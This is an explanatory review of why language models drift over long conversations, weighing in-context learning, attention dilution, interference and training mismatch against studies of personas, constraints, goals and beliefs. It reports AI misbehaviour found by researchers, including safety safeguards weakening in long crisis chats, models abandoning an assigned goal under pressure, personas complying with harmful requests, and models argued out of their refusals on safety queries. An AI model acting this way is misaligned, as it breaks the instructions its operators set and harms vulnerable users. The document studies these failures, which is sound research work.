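# Why language models drift in long conversations: separating in-context learning from context-length degradation

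## What changes in long conversations, and three explanations for it

Large language models often behave differently late in a long conversation than they did at its start. For example, a model playing a character may begin to sound like an ordinary assistant, or a model may stop following a limit on the length of its answers. Drift is any such change that the model was not instructed to make. Many studies have found drift, but its cause is harder to establish because long conversations differ from short ones in several ways at once.

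The problem reached a wide public in August 2025, when OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement on how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, may give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

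OpenAI has worked on this since. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's figure of over 95 percent reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer and more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates that help the chatbot notice risk that builds up through subtle cues. A model that misses such a build-up may be behaving exactly as it did at the start while the user's situation changes, so this failure is not quite drift.

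The hotline example fits two explanations equally well. The model's safety training may weaken as the conversation gets longer, as the word "degrade" suggests, or the model may have learned from hours of sympathetic agreement to keep agreeing in this conversation.

### What the model reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In English, a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model writes one token at a time, each based on the text before it.

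The context window is the largest amount of text a model can work with at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for most of its recent Claude models and 200,000 for the others. Within a conversation, the model has no memory beyond this text. Each time the user sends a message, the model receives the whole conversation again as input, including its own earlier replies. Some chat products drop the oldest messages when the window fills up, which explains why a model stops following an instruction that was in one of them. Another explanation is needed when the instruction is still in the window.

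At the top of the context usually stands the system prompt, a text in which the developer sets out the model's role, rules and tone. It stays the same while the conversation grows beneath it. A turn is one message, from the user or from the model, and an exchange is a user's message plus the reply. (Papers often use "turn" for the pair, which makes their lengths awkward to compare.)

Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For every new token, the model divides a fixed total weight among the tokens so far, so each token in a longer text gets a smaller share on average. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this an "attention budget" and points out that *n* tokens form *n*² pairs, so a conversation twice as long has four times as many pairs to track.

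In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by patterns or evidence in the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, a model given three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word will supply the French without being asked to translate. Developers rely on this, and Anthropic strongly advises putting examples in prompts. The earlier turns of a long conversation may affect the model in the same way, even though nobody chose them as examples.

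### What studies measure

Researchers have looked for drift in at least six kinds of behaviour, including persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines persona drift as a progressive divergence from the model's role. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and scored their knowledge, style and whether they stayed in character over more than 100 exchanges. Fidelity fell on all three measures. The longest dialogues ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within every model's context window, so the persona instruction was still in context.

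To measure goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt gives the model a goal, such as keeping the portfolio's carbon emissions low. Emails and news articles then push it towards profit but never instruct it to switch goals. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget invested in goal-aligned stocks, relative to an undisturbed run. If the share is 80 percent in the undisturbed run and 60 percent under pressure, the drift is 0.2. All four models drifted to some degree.

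Compliance with instructions is easier to check. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in simulated conversations of 50 exchanges, using constraints taken from real chat logs, such as a ban on pronouns. Even when a single constraint was given in the first message and never changed, average accuracy dropped by 26 percent between the first reply and the last.

Changes in beliefs and judgements can be measured by comparing a model's answers with and without the earlier context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers to the same question before and after it has debated, read about or researched a topic. GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7 percent of cases after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tests models as judges of computer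 code, forum comments or meals. Each item appears either in a clean conversation or after a series of verdicts that are 90 percent "yes" or 90 percent "no". The history changes the probability of a "no" by roughly five percentage points on average.

Finally, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured task accuracy in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per user message. Average performance was 90 percent when models got the full instructions at once and 65 percent when they got them in pieces. The drop appeared even in conversations of two exchanges, so length alone is unlikely to explain all of it.

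### A shift is not the same as more mistakes

A falling score can mean that the model's answers have shifted in a particular direction or that they have become less dependable. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a shift in which the answers of a model given a persona came to resemble those of the same model without one as the dialogues went on. Temkit also found a shift, towards the verdicts already in the conversation, with "no" having a stronger effect than "yes".

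Laban and colleagues ran each task many times and measured both aptitude, the performance in the best runs, and unreliability, the gap between the best and worst runs. When the instruction arrived in pieces, aptitude fell a little and unreliability rose a great deal. The models could still do the tasks, but it became much harder to predict which runs would succeed.

Some measures of drift cannot distinguish one kind of change from another. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compare a model's next-token probabilities with those of a reference model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They found that the divergence levels off, which counts against the common view that decay is unstoppable. But the divergence measures only the size of the difference, not its direction, so a model that grows steadily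 chattier and one that grows erratic could get the same score.

An apparent loss of accuracy can also come from a habit the model formed earlier in the conversation. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models maths problems one piece at a time. One small model, Mistral-7B, solved 3 of 48 problems when it could see its own earlier replies and 17 when it could not. When it could see them, it had asked for more information at each step and tended to keep asking after the last piece had arrived. Right-or-wrong scoring counts this as error, but the behaviour looks a lot like imitation of its earlier replies.

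### The three explanations

According to the learning explanation, drift happens because the model infers from the conversation how it should behave. It uses everything so far, including its own replies, as evidence about what kind of conversation this is. Temkit explains the effect of past verdicts this way, with whole dialogues taking the place of the usual short labelled examples. Geng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two models that shifted only slightly after long reading. They attribute the small shifts to a limited ability to learn from long contexts, but did not test this interpretation separately.

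The degradation explanation is that instructions lose influence as the context grows, whatever the added text contains. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* traces one version to earlier work that found drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested decaying attention to the system prompt as a contributing cause. An instruction can lose influence without being forgotten. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) asked seven models to improve a research proposal repeatedly under fixed constraints and to restate those constraints along the way. The models restated them almost perfectly, but most broke or stretched at least one constraint in over half of their runs. This rules out simple forgetting, but it leaves open whether the constraints lost influence relative to the rest of the context or the requests for something "more novel"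 taught the models to prioritize novelty.

According to the training-mismatch explanation, long conversations differ from the shorter ones used in training, so good behaviour may not carry over to them. Anthropic offers this explanation alongside the attention budget, saying that shorter sequences are more common in training data, so models have less experience with relations that span a whole long context. Under both explanations, models do worse in long contexts than in short ones, so telling the two apart requires comparing models that were trained differently.

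Another explanation is interference, in which text harms performance by competing with the relevant text for attention. Like in-context learning, interference depends on content, but it does not require the model to infer anything from the competing text. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) makes related distinctions between "attention pollution" by earlier errors or distractions, "attention dilution" by a growing amount of less relevant history, and the fading of standing constraints. Because of interference, a simple contrast between content and length is not enough, since showing that content matters does not show that the model learned from it.

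Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant to answer in formal English, without slang or jokes, and the user writes casually. At turn 2 the assistant replies formally, but by turn 40 it opens a reply with "Ha, good one!"

By turn 40, the context contains twenty casual messages from the user and nineteen earlier replies, some of them already slightly informal. Under the learning explanation, these messages are evidence that the conversation is casual, and they can outweigh the single instruction at the top to be formal. The assistant would therefore have stayed formal if the user had written formally throughout.

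Under the degradation explanation, the length of the conversation can cause drift even if nobody uses slang. If the system prompt is 40 tokens long and each message is 200, the prompt makes up a sixth of the text before the first reply and about 0.5% before turn 40. (A model may still give its system prompt far more attention than its length would suggest.) The solicitor's assistant would again become less formal, drifting back towards the friendly manner that chatbots have by default. Yet the whole conversation is under 8,000 tokens, less than 1% of a million-token window.

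According to the mismatch explanation, the model loses its formal tone because it rarely had to keep one up for forty turns in training, so it learned to be formal at turn 2 but not specifically at turn 40. If this is right, a model with the same architecture that was trained on long formal conversations should keep its tone whether or not the conversation contains slang.

### Everything grows at once

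The chatty reply at turn 40 doesn't show which of these explanations is right. By then the conversation has more turns, more tokens, more of the casual content that may have caused the change, and more of the model's own replies. All of these increase together in a natural conversation, so formality would fall as the turns increase whichever of them is responsible. This confound affects the whole subject. Şenol adds that later questions may be harder than earlier ones, in which case accuracy would fall even if the context did no harm.

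Removing one factor tends to change the others. When Şenol deleted the model's earlier replies, GPT-4o-mini solved 43 of 48 problems instead of 33, but the deletion also shortened the context and moved every remaining message to a new position, so he does not attribute the gain to the content of the replies alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* when they replaced earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged". They therefore added a length-matched control, which repeats the word until each replacement is as long as the original reply.

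Real chat logs are harder to edit in this way, so researchers have to separate the effects of context length and earlier examples statistically. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviours that researchers link to users' delusions, varies how many earlier messages are in the chatbot's context. A chatbot that has already encouraged a delusion ten times has both a long context and ten examples of doing so, so the analysis treats context depth and the frequency of the same behaviour in earlier replies as separate predictors.

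When experimenters control what fills the conversation, length can even improve accuracy. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, placed up to twenty turns of different kinds before a yes-or-no factual question. Accuracy rose with length for all three models when the turns were empty procedural confirmations, but fell with length for one of them, Qwen2.5, when the turns were misleading. These were small models on a single task, but it is hard to explain by length alone why the effect of adding turns depended on what they contained.

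The cause matters because each explanation calls for a different repair. If instructions lose influence, repeating them should help; if the model has learned from the conversation, the misleading material must be removed; and if training is at fault, developers need to include longer conversations in it. Safety testers could also reproduce a content-driven failure with a few well-chosen messages (Temkit got the same shift from five exchanges as from fifty), whereas a failure caused by length alone would appear only in long runs. In the case of the suicidal user, the wrong repair has its own drawback, since clearing the history to remove a bad pattern also removes what the user has disclosed.

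## What each explanation predicts

A simple model of each explanation makes it easier to find cases where their predictions differ. Bayes' rule can model learning, and the formula that divides a model's attention among tokens can model degradation. For training mismatch, the main quantity is how often a situation occurred in training.

### Learning as updating on evidence

Suppose there are two hypotheses about a conversation: it calls for the behaviour that the system prompt requested, or it calls for the drifted behaviour. The odds of drift are the probability of the second hypothesis divided by that of the first. Under Bayes' rule, each turn multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that turn would be if the second hypothesis were true. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

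log-odds of drift = prior log-odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios of all turns so far

The prior is the starting point, which depends on the model's training and its system prompt.

Suppose the assistant told to write formal English starts with odds of 99 to 1 against a chatty reply, and each casual turn is 1.5 times as likely in a casual conversation as in a formal one. The probability of a chatty reply rises from 1 percent to 7 percent after five casual turns, 47 percent after 11, and 97 percent after 20. The change looks sudden in the middle even though every turn adds the same amount of evidence.

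A turn that is equally likely in both kinds of conversation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a thousand such turns would leave the odds at 99 to 1. A formal message from the user has a ratio below 1 and moves the odds back towards formality. In this model, drift depends on the dose of casual turns, not on the length of the conversation or the order of its turns.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a model of this kind to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed it up to 128 chat exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a certain persona would, for example a narcissist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. Evidence built up more slowly than the number of examples *N*, so their formula raises *N* to a power below 1:

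log-odds of the persona = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

Here *b* is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the discount for repetition. The persona becomes the more likely behaviour when the log-odds reach zero, at *N* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α)). In the formality example, an illustrative discount of α = 0.3 would delay the point of even odds from about 11 turns to about 32.

The full formula also has a term for activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards or away from a persona. Steering acts like a change in the prior and moves the S-shaped curve left or right. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual behaviour across five personas. This is a very close fit, but the tasks were favourable to it because every example pointed the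 same way, whereas real conversations usually contain mixed evidence. The researchers also fitted averages rather than individual responses, which made a close fit easier to achieve.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a more general law. Their ideal learner gives each possible task *m* a prior probability ρₘ, and each task gives the observed example a probability Pₘ. After *n* identical examples, the probability of another one is:

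Σ ρₘPₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σ ρₘPₘⁿ

Each example multiplies a task's weight by Pₘ, so the task that fits the examples best ends up with nearly all the weight. The curve then levels off at that task's Pₘ, which may be well below 1. A small shift that stops growing can therefore come from in-context learning.

Arora and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. Instruction training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviours, but enough examples could still bring them out. In the formality example, starting at 990 to 1 instead of 99 to 1 would delay even odds by fewer than six turns, so a lower prior may offer limited protection.

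The Bayesian law fit seven real models about as well as a logistic curve did, with an average error of 0.163 against 0.160. This evidence therefore doesn't prove that language models apply Bayes' rule, and Arora and colleagues don't claim that the models are Bayesian learners. They also left out the last tenth of each context window because many models got worse there, so their fits cover in-context learning where it works well and provide little evidence about nearly full contexts.

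The experiments on past verdicts partly support the model. It predicts that a skewed history will affect uncertain judgments most, since a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a probability of 50 percent to 60 percent but raises 1 percent to only 1.5 percent. Temkit found that skewed histories had about twice the effect on items where the judge was already uncertain, though this is weak evidence because random disturbance would also affect those items most. Five skewed turns had the same effect wherever they appeared in a history of 50, as the model predicts. But simple accumulation cannot explain why five skewed turns had as much effect as 50. The effect may have levelled off before the fifth turn, but Temkit did not test shorter histories.

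### Degradation as a shrinking share of attention

When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier text) gives every earlier token a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the instruction is treated as a single token with score *s*, and the other tokens have scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, then:

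instruction's share = exp(*s*) / [exp(*s*) + exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …]

If the instruction has an attention score of 5 and every other token scores 0, the instruction's share of attention among 1,000 other tokens is 148/1,148, or about 13 percent, since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1. Among 10,000 other tokens, its share is about 1.5 percent. The extra 9,000 tokens can be about anything, as long as they score 0. Most of the loss comes early, and the share is already down to 7 percent at 2,000 tokens.

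This decline is a general property of softmax. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if scores stay within fixed bounds, every token's share of attention must shrink in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of tokens *n* grows. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other, so a score of 5 is realistic, but it reached 14.8 in one head of the smaller model. A token that far above 10,000 others would still receive 99.6 percent of that head's attention, so a few heads like this might preserve an instruction's influence for a very long time.

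To keep a constant share of attention, an instruction's score has to rise with the logarithm of the context length. A score of 5 at 1,000 tokens would have to rise to about 7.3 at 10,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives this requirement and shows that sparse attention can avoid it by giving low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that ordinary softmax attention lost substantially less retrieval accuracy in long contexts when it was scaled by the logarithm of the length. The expected amount of dilution therefore depends on a model's architecture.

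Repeating the instruction should help too. In the example, ten copies among 10,000 neutral tokens would together receive 13 percent of the attention, the same as one copy among 1,000. *LongGuard* (2026) found a similar effect in guardrails, models that check text for unsafe content. Attention to an unsafe passage shrank as the text around it grew, but when the researchers repeated the passage, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at about 250. Length thus affects dilution only by changing the ratio of other text to important text.

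The formula does not show how much attention an instruction needs. A model might follow a formality rule well when the rule gets 1.5 percent of the attention, or it might start to fail at 10 percent. The degradation explanation makes a clearer prediction about the direction of drift. As a system prompt loses influence, behaviour should return to the model's default, so an assistant instructed to be unusually chatty should become less chatty as neutral text accumulates.

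### Interference from competing text

If 20 tokens that also score 5 are added to the 1,000 neutral ones, the instruction's share drops from 13 percent to 3.6 percent. The added tokens might come from a style guide that the user has pasted into the conversation. Each takes as much attention as 148 neutral tokens, so it would take almost 3,000 extra neutral tokens to cause the same drop. Among 10,000 neutral tokens, the same 20 tokens would reduce the share only from 1.5 percent to 1.1 percent.

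The difference between rivals and neutral text can be even larger in practice. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) tested models on answering questions from one useful passage among many distractors. "Hard" distractors were on the same topic but lacked the answer, while "easy" ones repeated a few filler sentences. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information, a hard distractor's token weighed about 340 times as much as an easy one's, so when a tenth of the distractors were hard, they accounted for about 97 percent of the competition for attention.

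The first pieces of competing text cause much of the damage, so later ones add less. With the context length fixed at 128,000 tokens, making just a tenth of the distractors hard caused 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss of accuracy on one set of questions. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar curve for contradictory statements. In contexts of 2,048 tokens, one statement giving a wrong value for the requested code reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.37 on average, which divides its probability by about four. Six or more such statements reduced the log-probability by 3.45 on average.

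Interference can also make length matter. When Gao and colleagues shortened contexts from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the mix of distractors the same, accuracy improved by similar amounts whether 20, 50 or 80 percent of the distractors were hard. A longer context with the same mix contains more distractors. Even without deliberate distractors, a longer text is more likely to include a passage that happens to resemble the instruction. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) models interference as a failure that occurs when the highest-scoring distractor outscores the relevant text, and treats dilution by many weaker tokens as a separate cause of failure.

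Interference and learning can also predict opposite changes in behavior. Suppose the pasted style guide tells employees to write formal emails. Its wording resembles the system prompt's, so it could take attention from the system prompt and make the assistant less formal. If the assistant were learning from the style guide, it should become more formal, or at least stay the same.

### Situations that training did not cover

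Long conversations may be unusual for a model in several ways, including the distance between related pieces of text. Many models encode how far apart two tokens are, and large distances are rare in training even when the training texts are long. A sequence of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart. In a widely used training corpus cut to that length, *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that distances of 1,536 tokens or more made up less than 5 percent of the total. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that rare positions contribute almost nothing to the training loss, so training hardly adjusts the model to handle them.

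To test whether this rarity affects performance, An and colleagues trained two small models with windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. They regularly measured the longest context in which each model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The two models reached the same length once they had seen the relevant distance about equally often, although the model with the shorter window needed much more training. How often a model had seen that distance therefore predicted its performance better than the size of its window did.

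Distance is an unlikely cause in the formality example, since developers train many current models on far longer texts. The number of turns may be more unusual in the training data. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) examined two open datasets that developers use to turn base models into assistants. In one, Tulu, 95.5 percent of the conversations consist of one message and one reply. In the other, SmolTalk, 70 percent are longer, but nearly all of those have three or six turns. If a model were trained only on these, almost none of its training conversations would reach turn 40, however short the messages were.

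In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the number of turns in conversations of at most 4,700 tokens. A judge compared answers that Olmo 3 7B, an open model, gave late in a conversation with its answers to the same requests asked on their own. The late answers won 30.1 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. After further training on 10,000 synthetic conversations of up to eight user messages, the late answers won 42.9 percent of the time. Training of this kind also slowed the decline in performance over successive turns, as the mismatch explanation predicts.

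Yet extra turns do not always reduce accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), accuracy stayed about the same when a four-turn conversation was lengthened by repeating a turn without changing the user's request. Accuracy fell when the added turns changed what the user wanted. These conversations were too short to show what would happen at turn 40.

Another mismatch is that developers often train a model on conversations with ready-made assistant replies, whereas in use it has to continue from its own. A poor reply puts the model in a situation slightly unlike those in training, which makes another poor reply more likely. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) relates this to a result about learning by imitation, in which total errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. In the worst case, doubling the length of a conversation would quadruple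 the errors. Both this account and the in-context learning explanation predict that replacing the model's replies with better ones should help, so that experiment alone cannot separate the two.

Unlike in-context learning and degradation, training mismatch predicts no particular direction of drift, because training has not settled what the model should do in unfamiliar situations. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added random tokens after requests to AI agents. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 percent to about 40 percent, while Grok 4 Fast's fell substantially. They suggest that long inputs may fall outside what training covered and that the two models' safety training may differ. A general weakening of safety training would not by itself explain why GPT-4.1-nano refused more.

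Some experiments on length may actually measure a mismatch with training. Masked filler takes up positions but the model cannot attend to it, so it increases the distance between visible tokens without competing for attention. When Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, retrieval accuracy did not fall if the filler was visible, but it fell by 46 percentage points if the same filler was masked. Liu attributes the drop to long gaps between visible tokens, which never occur in training. The attention formula alone would predict the opposite result, because only visible filler takes attention.

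### Why reversing the content is a sharper test

Suppose an experiment replaces casual messages with neutral text of the same length, and the drift disappears. The casual messages may still have caused the drift through interference, by competing with the system prompt for attention in a way that the neutral text did not. Varying the number of casual messages does not rule out interference either, because more competing messages would also cause more drift.

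A better comparison replaces the casual messages with formal ones of the same length and on the same subjects. If the assistant has learned from the conversation, casual messages should make it less formal than neutral messages do, and formal messages should make it more formal. The assistant's replies in the neutral condition must therefore leave room for change in both directions. If the messages only take attention from the instruction, both kinds should push the assistant towards its default, as long as they take the same amount of attention.

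Reversing the competing text may not separate the two explanations when that text contains an answer the model can copy. If a contradictory statement gives a different code, the model could retrieve that code by mistake, and reversing the statement would then reverse the error. It is safer to test the model on a new case that the conversation has not answered.

Temkit's experiment meets this condition because the history contains verdicts on other items, and new verdicts shifted towards the majority verdict, as learning predicts. But even a balanced history moved new verdicts towards "no", so part of the effect does not depend on which verdict is in the majority. For example, if a negative history raises the chance of a "no" by 6 percentage points and a positive one lowers it by 4, then 5 points depend on the history's content and 1 point is a general shift towards "no". An experimenter who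 tested only the negative history would have attributed all 6 points to learning.

Geng and colleagues found a comparable reversal with long political texts. After models read conservative or progressive works, their answers to survey questions moved towards the politics of the text. The shifts after conservative works were larger, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and had more room to move in the conservative direction. Masking the sentences most closely related to each survey question did not consistently weaken the shift, which suggests that the models were responding to the general outlook of the text rather than copying particular answers.

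The explanations can also both be true. Suppose that filler weakens the formality instruction enough to reduce the prior odds from 99:1 to 20:1. Filler alone would raise the chance of a chatty reply only from 1 percent to about 5 percent, but reaching even odds would then take just over seven casual turns instead of 11. Degradation would make learning faster, and an experiment that varied only content or only length would miss the combined effect.

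The table shows what each explanation predicts when it acts alone. It treats interference separately because it makes some of the same predictions as learning. Curve shape is the least reliable of these tests, since a threshold in behaviour could turn a smooth loss of attention into a sudden change. Better training could also reduce drift from any of these causes, for instance by teaching a model to give its system prompt more weight. (Model size offers a further test, because models that learn better from context should drift more if learning is the cause.)

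| Test | Learning | Degradation | Interference | Training mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add neutral filler | No effect | Drift grows | Little effect unless some of the filler competes with the instruction | Drift appears when distances or turn counts become rare in training |
| Increase the dose at fixed length | Drift grows, then levels off | No effect | Drift grows, with the first rivals doing the most harm | No effect |
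| Observe the direction of drift | Towards the pattern in the conversation | Towards the model's default | Towards the default, or towards an answer in the competing text | No particular direction; models may differ |
| Reverse the content at fixed length | Drift reverses | No change | No change if both versions compete equally and contain no answer to copy | No change |
| Plot drift over turns | S-shaped, or an early plateau | Influence falls fastest at first, then more slowly | A sharp change when rivals appear, then a plateau | Change begins where training examples become scarce |
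| Train on longer conversations | Little change unless training teaches the model to discount such evidence | Little change unless training sharpens attention | Little change unless training teaches the model to ignore rivals | Drift shrinks |

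## Studies that track behaviour as conversations grow

The simplest way to study drift is to measure the same behaviour at several points in a conversation and plot it against length. The curves usually fall. Their shape seldom shows whether in-context learning or context-length degradation is the cause, but some studies also include comparisons that better separate the two.

### Constraints over 50 exchanges

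To build SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues collected 1,446 constraints from a dataset of a million real chats, leaving out those that models meet without being asked, such as answering in proper English. They also generated 50 everyday questions for each of 200 fictional users. Versions of the test differ only in the constraints and their timing. A reply succeeds if it meets all the constraints in force at that point. A judge model scores the replies, and it was right about 94 percent of the time on answers already known to meet or break the constraints.

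| When the user gives constraints | Average fall in accuracy, first reply to last |
|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% |
| Three at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, then two more at intervals of 5 or 10 exchanges | 63% |
| Up to three at a time, at random intervals, adding to earlier ones or replacing them | 27% |

The 63 percent figure exaggerates drift, because the last reply has to meet three constraints and the first reply only one. Even without drifting, a model that met each constraint 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, would succeed on 80 percent of replies with one constraint and 51 percent with three. A fairer comparison is between the version that adds constraints one by one and the version that gives three at the start. Once the third constraint arrived, accuracy was lower when constraints were added one by one, so they seem harder to follow that way than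 when given together.

When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers dropped its oldest messages, which could include a constraint from the start. The version with random changes helps with this problem because the user had always stated the current constraints within the last 15 exchanges. Accuracy in that version still fell by 27 percent. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the largest Qwen3 model stayed above 70 percent throughout, and most others ended below 60 percent.

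In another version, the user replaced the constraint every 5 or 10 exchanges. Each time, average accuracy returned to the level of the first reply, even at the 41st exchange. This is hard to explain with simple forms of either degradation or learning. Forty exchanges of earlier text should dilute the new constraint. Most of the model's earlier replies should also break it, since the test excludes constraints that models meet by default, so a model that learned from those replies would comply less. A new instruction seems to outweigh both effects, at least briefly. Accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first message, perhaps because the context was longer or contained more replies that broke the constraint.

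### Personas over 100 rounds

In SEQUOR, the questions late in a conversation differ from the early ones and may be harder. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of personas. They generated long dialogues, cut each one at ten points ranging from an empty history to the full dialogue, and asked the same test questions after every cut. They also ran each dialogue with its messages in two different orders.

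Half the dialogues were interviews with the character, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The others were goal-oriented and used real users' requests, such as for a travel plan or a shortbread recipe. Persona fidelity within the dialogues fell in both settings, but it fell more in the goal-oriented one, even after controlling for the number of tokens. Part of the gap may come from the messages themselves, since a request for a recipe doesn't invite an answer in character the way a question about a favourite book does. On the fixed test questions, models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards their no-persona answers mainly in goal-oriented dialogues, but their answers about the character's background worsened about equally in both settings.

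In-context learning has difficulty explaining the interview results, because the interviews fill the context with in-character replies that should reinforce the persona, yet fidelity still fell. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing context dilutes the persona description, as a 2024 study of drift over eight rounds had also proposed, but they did not test this. In-context learning could also cause the decline if each reply is slightly less in character than the last, because the model would then imitate increasingly weak examples.

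The same drift made the models safer in one respect. At first, models with a persona complied with harmful requests more often than models without one. As the dialogues grew longer, they refused more of these requests and came to resemble the models without a persona. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first answered a question about causing someone pain in character, but refused to answer it after 102 rounds. A return to default behaviour, which degradation predicts, would explain this. It explains the responses to harmless requests in the interviews less well, because models with a persona refused more of these than models without one at the start, and then refused even more.

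### Beliefs after ten rounds of debate

The 54.7 percent shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs came from a setting designed to change them. Geng and colleagues paired models from different companies, gave them opposite sides of a question and told each to convince the other. They used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, chosen so that one model would accept the query and the other refuse. When the other model only had to persuade GPT-5, using relevant facts, the shift rose to 72.7 percent.

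Attributing such a shift to the arguments requires knowing how GPT-5 answers after ten rounds on an unrelated subject. The main results lack this control and compare each model only with itself before the debate. They also don't show how often GPT-5 changes its answer when asked the same question twice. Another of the study's tasks suggests that chance plays a small part, because GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in only 1.7 percent of cases after it researched political topics on the web. However, that task used different questions, and the research agent collected mostly short excerpts.

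Geng and colleagues also tracked the effect of persuasion over two to ten rounds. The models' stated beliefs changed early and then settled, while their choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew. Results were also mixed when the models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of text. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, while progressive texts tended to change an answer early or not at all.

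### Curves that level off

Dongre and colleagues, who found that drift levels off, measured it at each turn as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, GPT-4.1. If the test model gives a possible next token *y* the probability *q*(*y*) and the reference gives it *p*(*y*), the divergence is:

*D* = Σ *q*(*y*) log[*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)]

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the reference model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens and the test model splits it 50 to 50, the divergence is about 0.51.

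They then modelled the change from one turn to the next as a straight line plus noise:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise

If *b* is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, so it stays near an equilibrium of −*a*/*b*. For Llama-3.1-70B, Dongre and colleagues estimated *a* = 15.5 and *b* = −1.05, which puts the equilibrium at about 14.8. Every fitted slope was negative, which they interpret as a restoring force.

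A simpler explanation for a slope near −1 is that the divergence at each turn is a constant plus independent random noise. In that case, a lower value usually follows an unusually high one, and the expected slope is exactly −1. Most of the fitted slopes are close to −1, so the data may show only that divergence was roughly flat.

The design also limits what we can conclude from a flat curve. The fits come from a rewriting task of just eight turns, in which the model had to keep a formal academic tone while the user asked for a more conversational style and then a personal anecdote. Some of the change was therefore a response to instructions rather than drift. GPT-4.1 also read the same conversation as the test model, so if both became more casual by the same amount, the divergence between them would not change.

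A second apparent exception is *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a test of emotional understanding built from 200 real conversations between people and chatbots. Eleven models went through each conversation exchange by exchange, predicting how the person felt and which replies the person would prefer. Their performance did not differ significantly between conversations of up to six turns and longer ones. But the conversations were short. The evaluation uses about 24 model calls per conversation and four or five per exchange, which implies an average of only five or six exchanges.

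Lubrano and colleagues found that models' accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's behaviour fell from 0.866 in the first third of a conversation to 0.832 in the last. They think the likely reason is topic drift or growing ambiguity, which would mean the later questions were harder. The models were commenting on past conversations, so the test provides little evidence about how a model's own behaviour changes.

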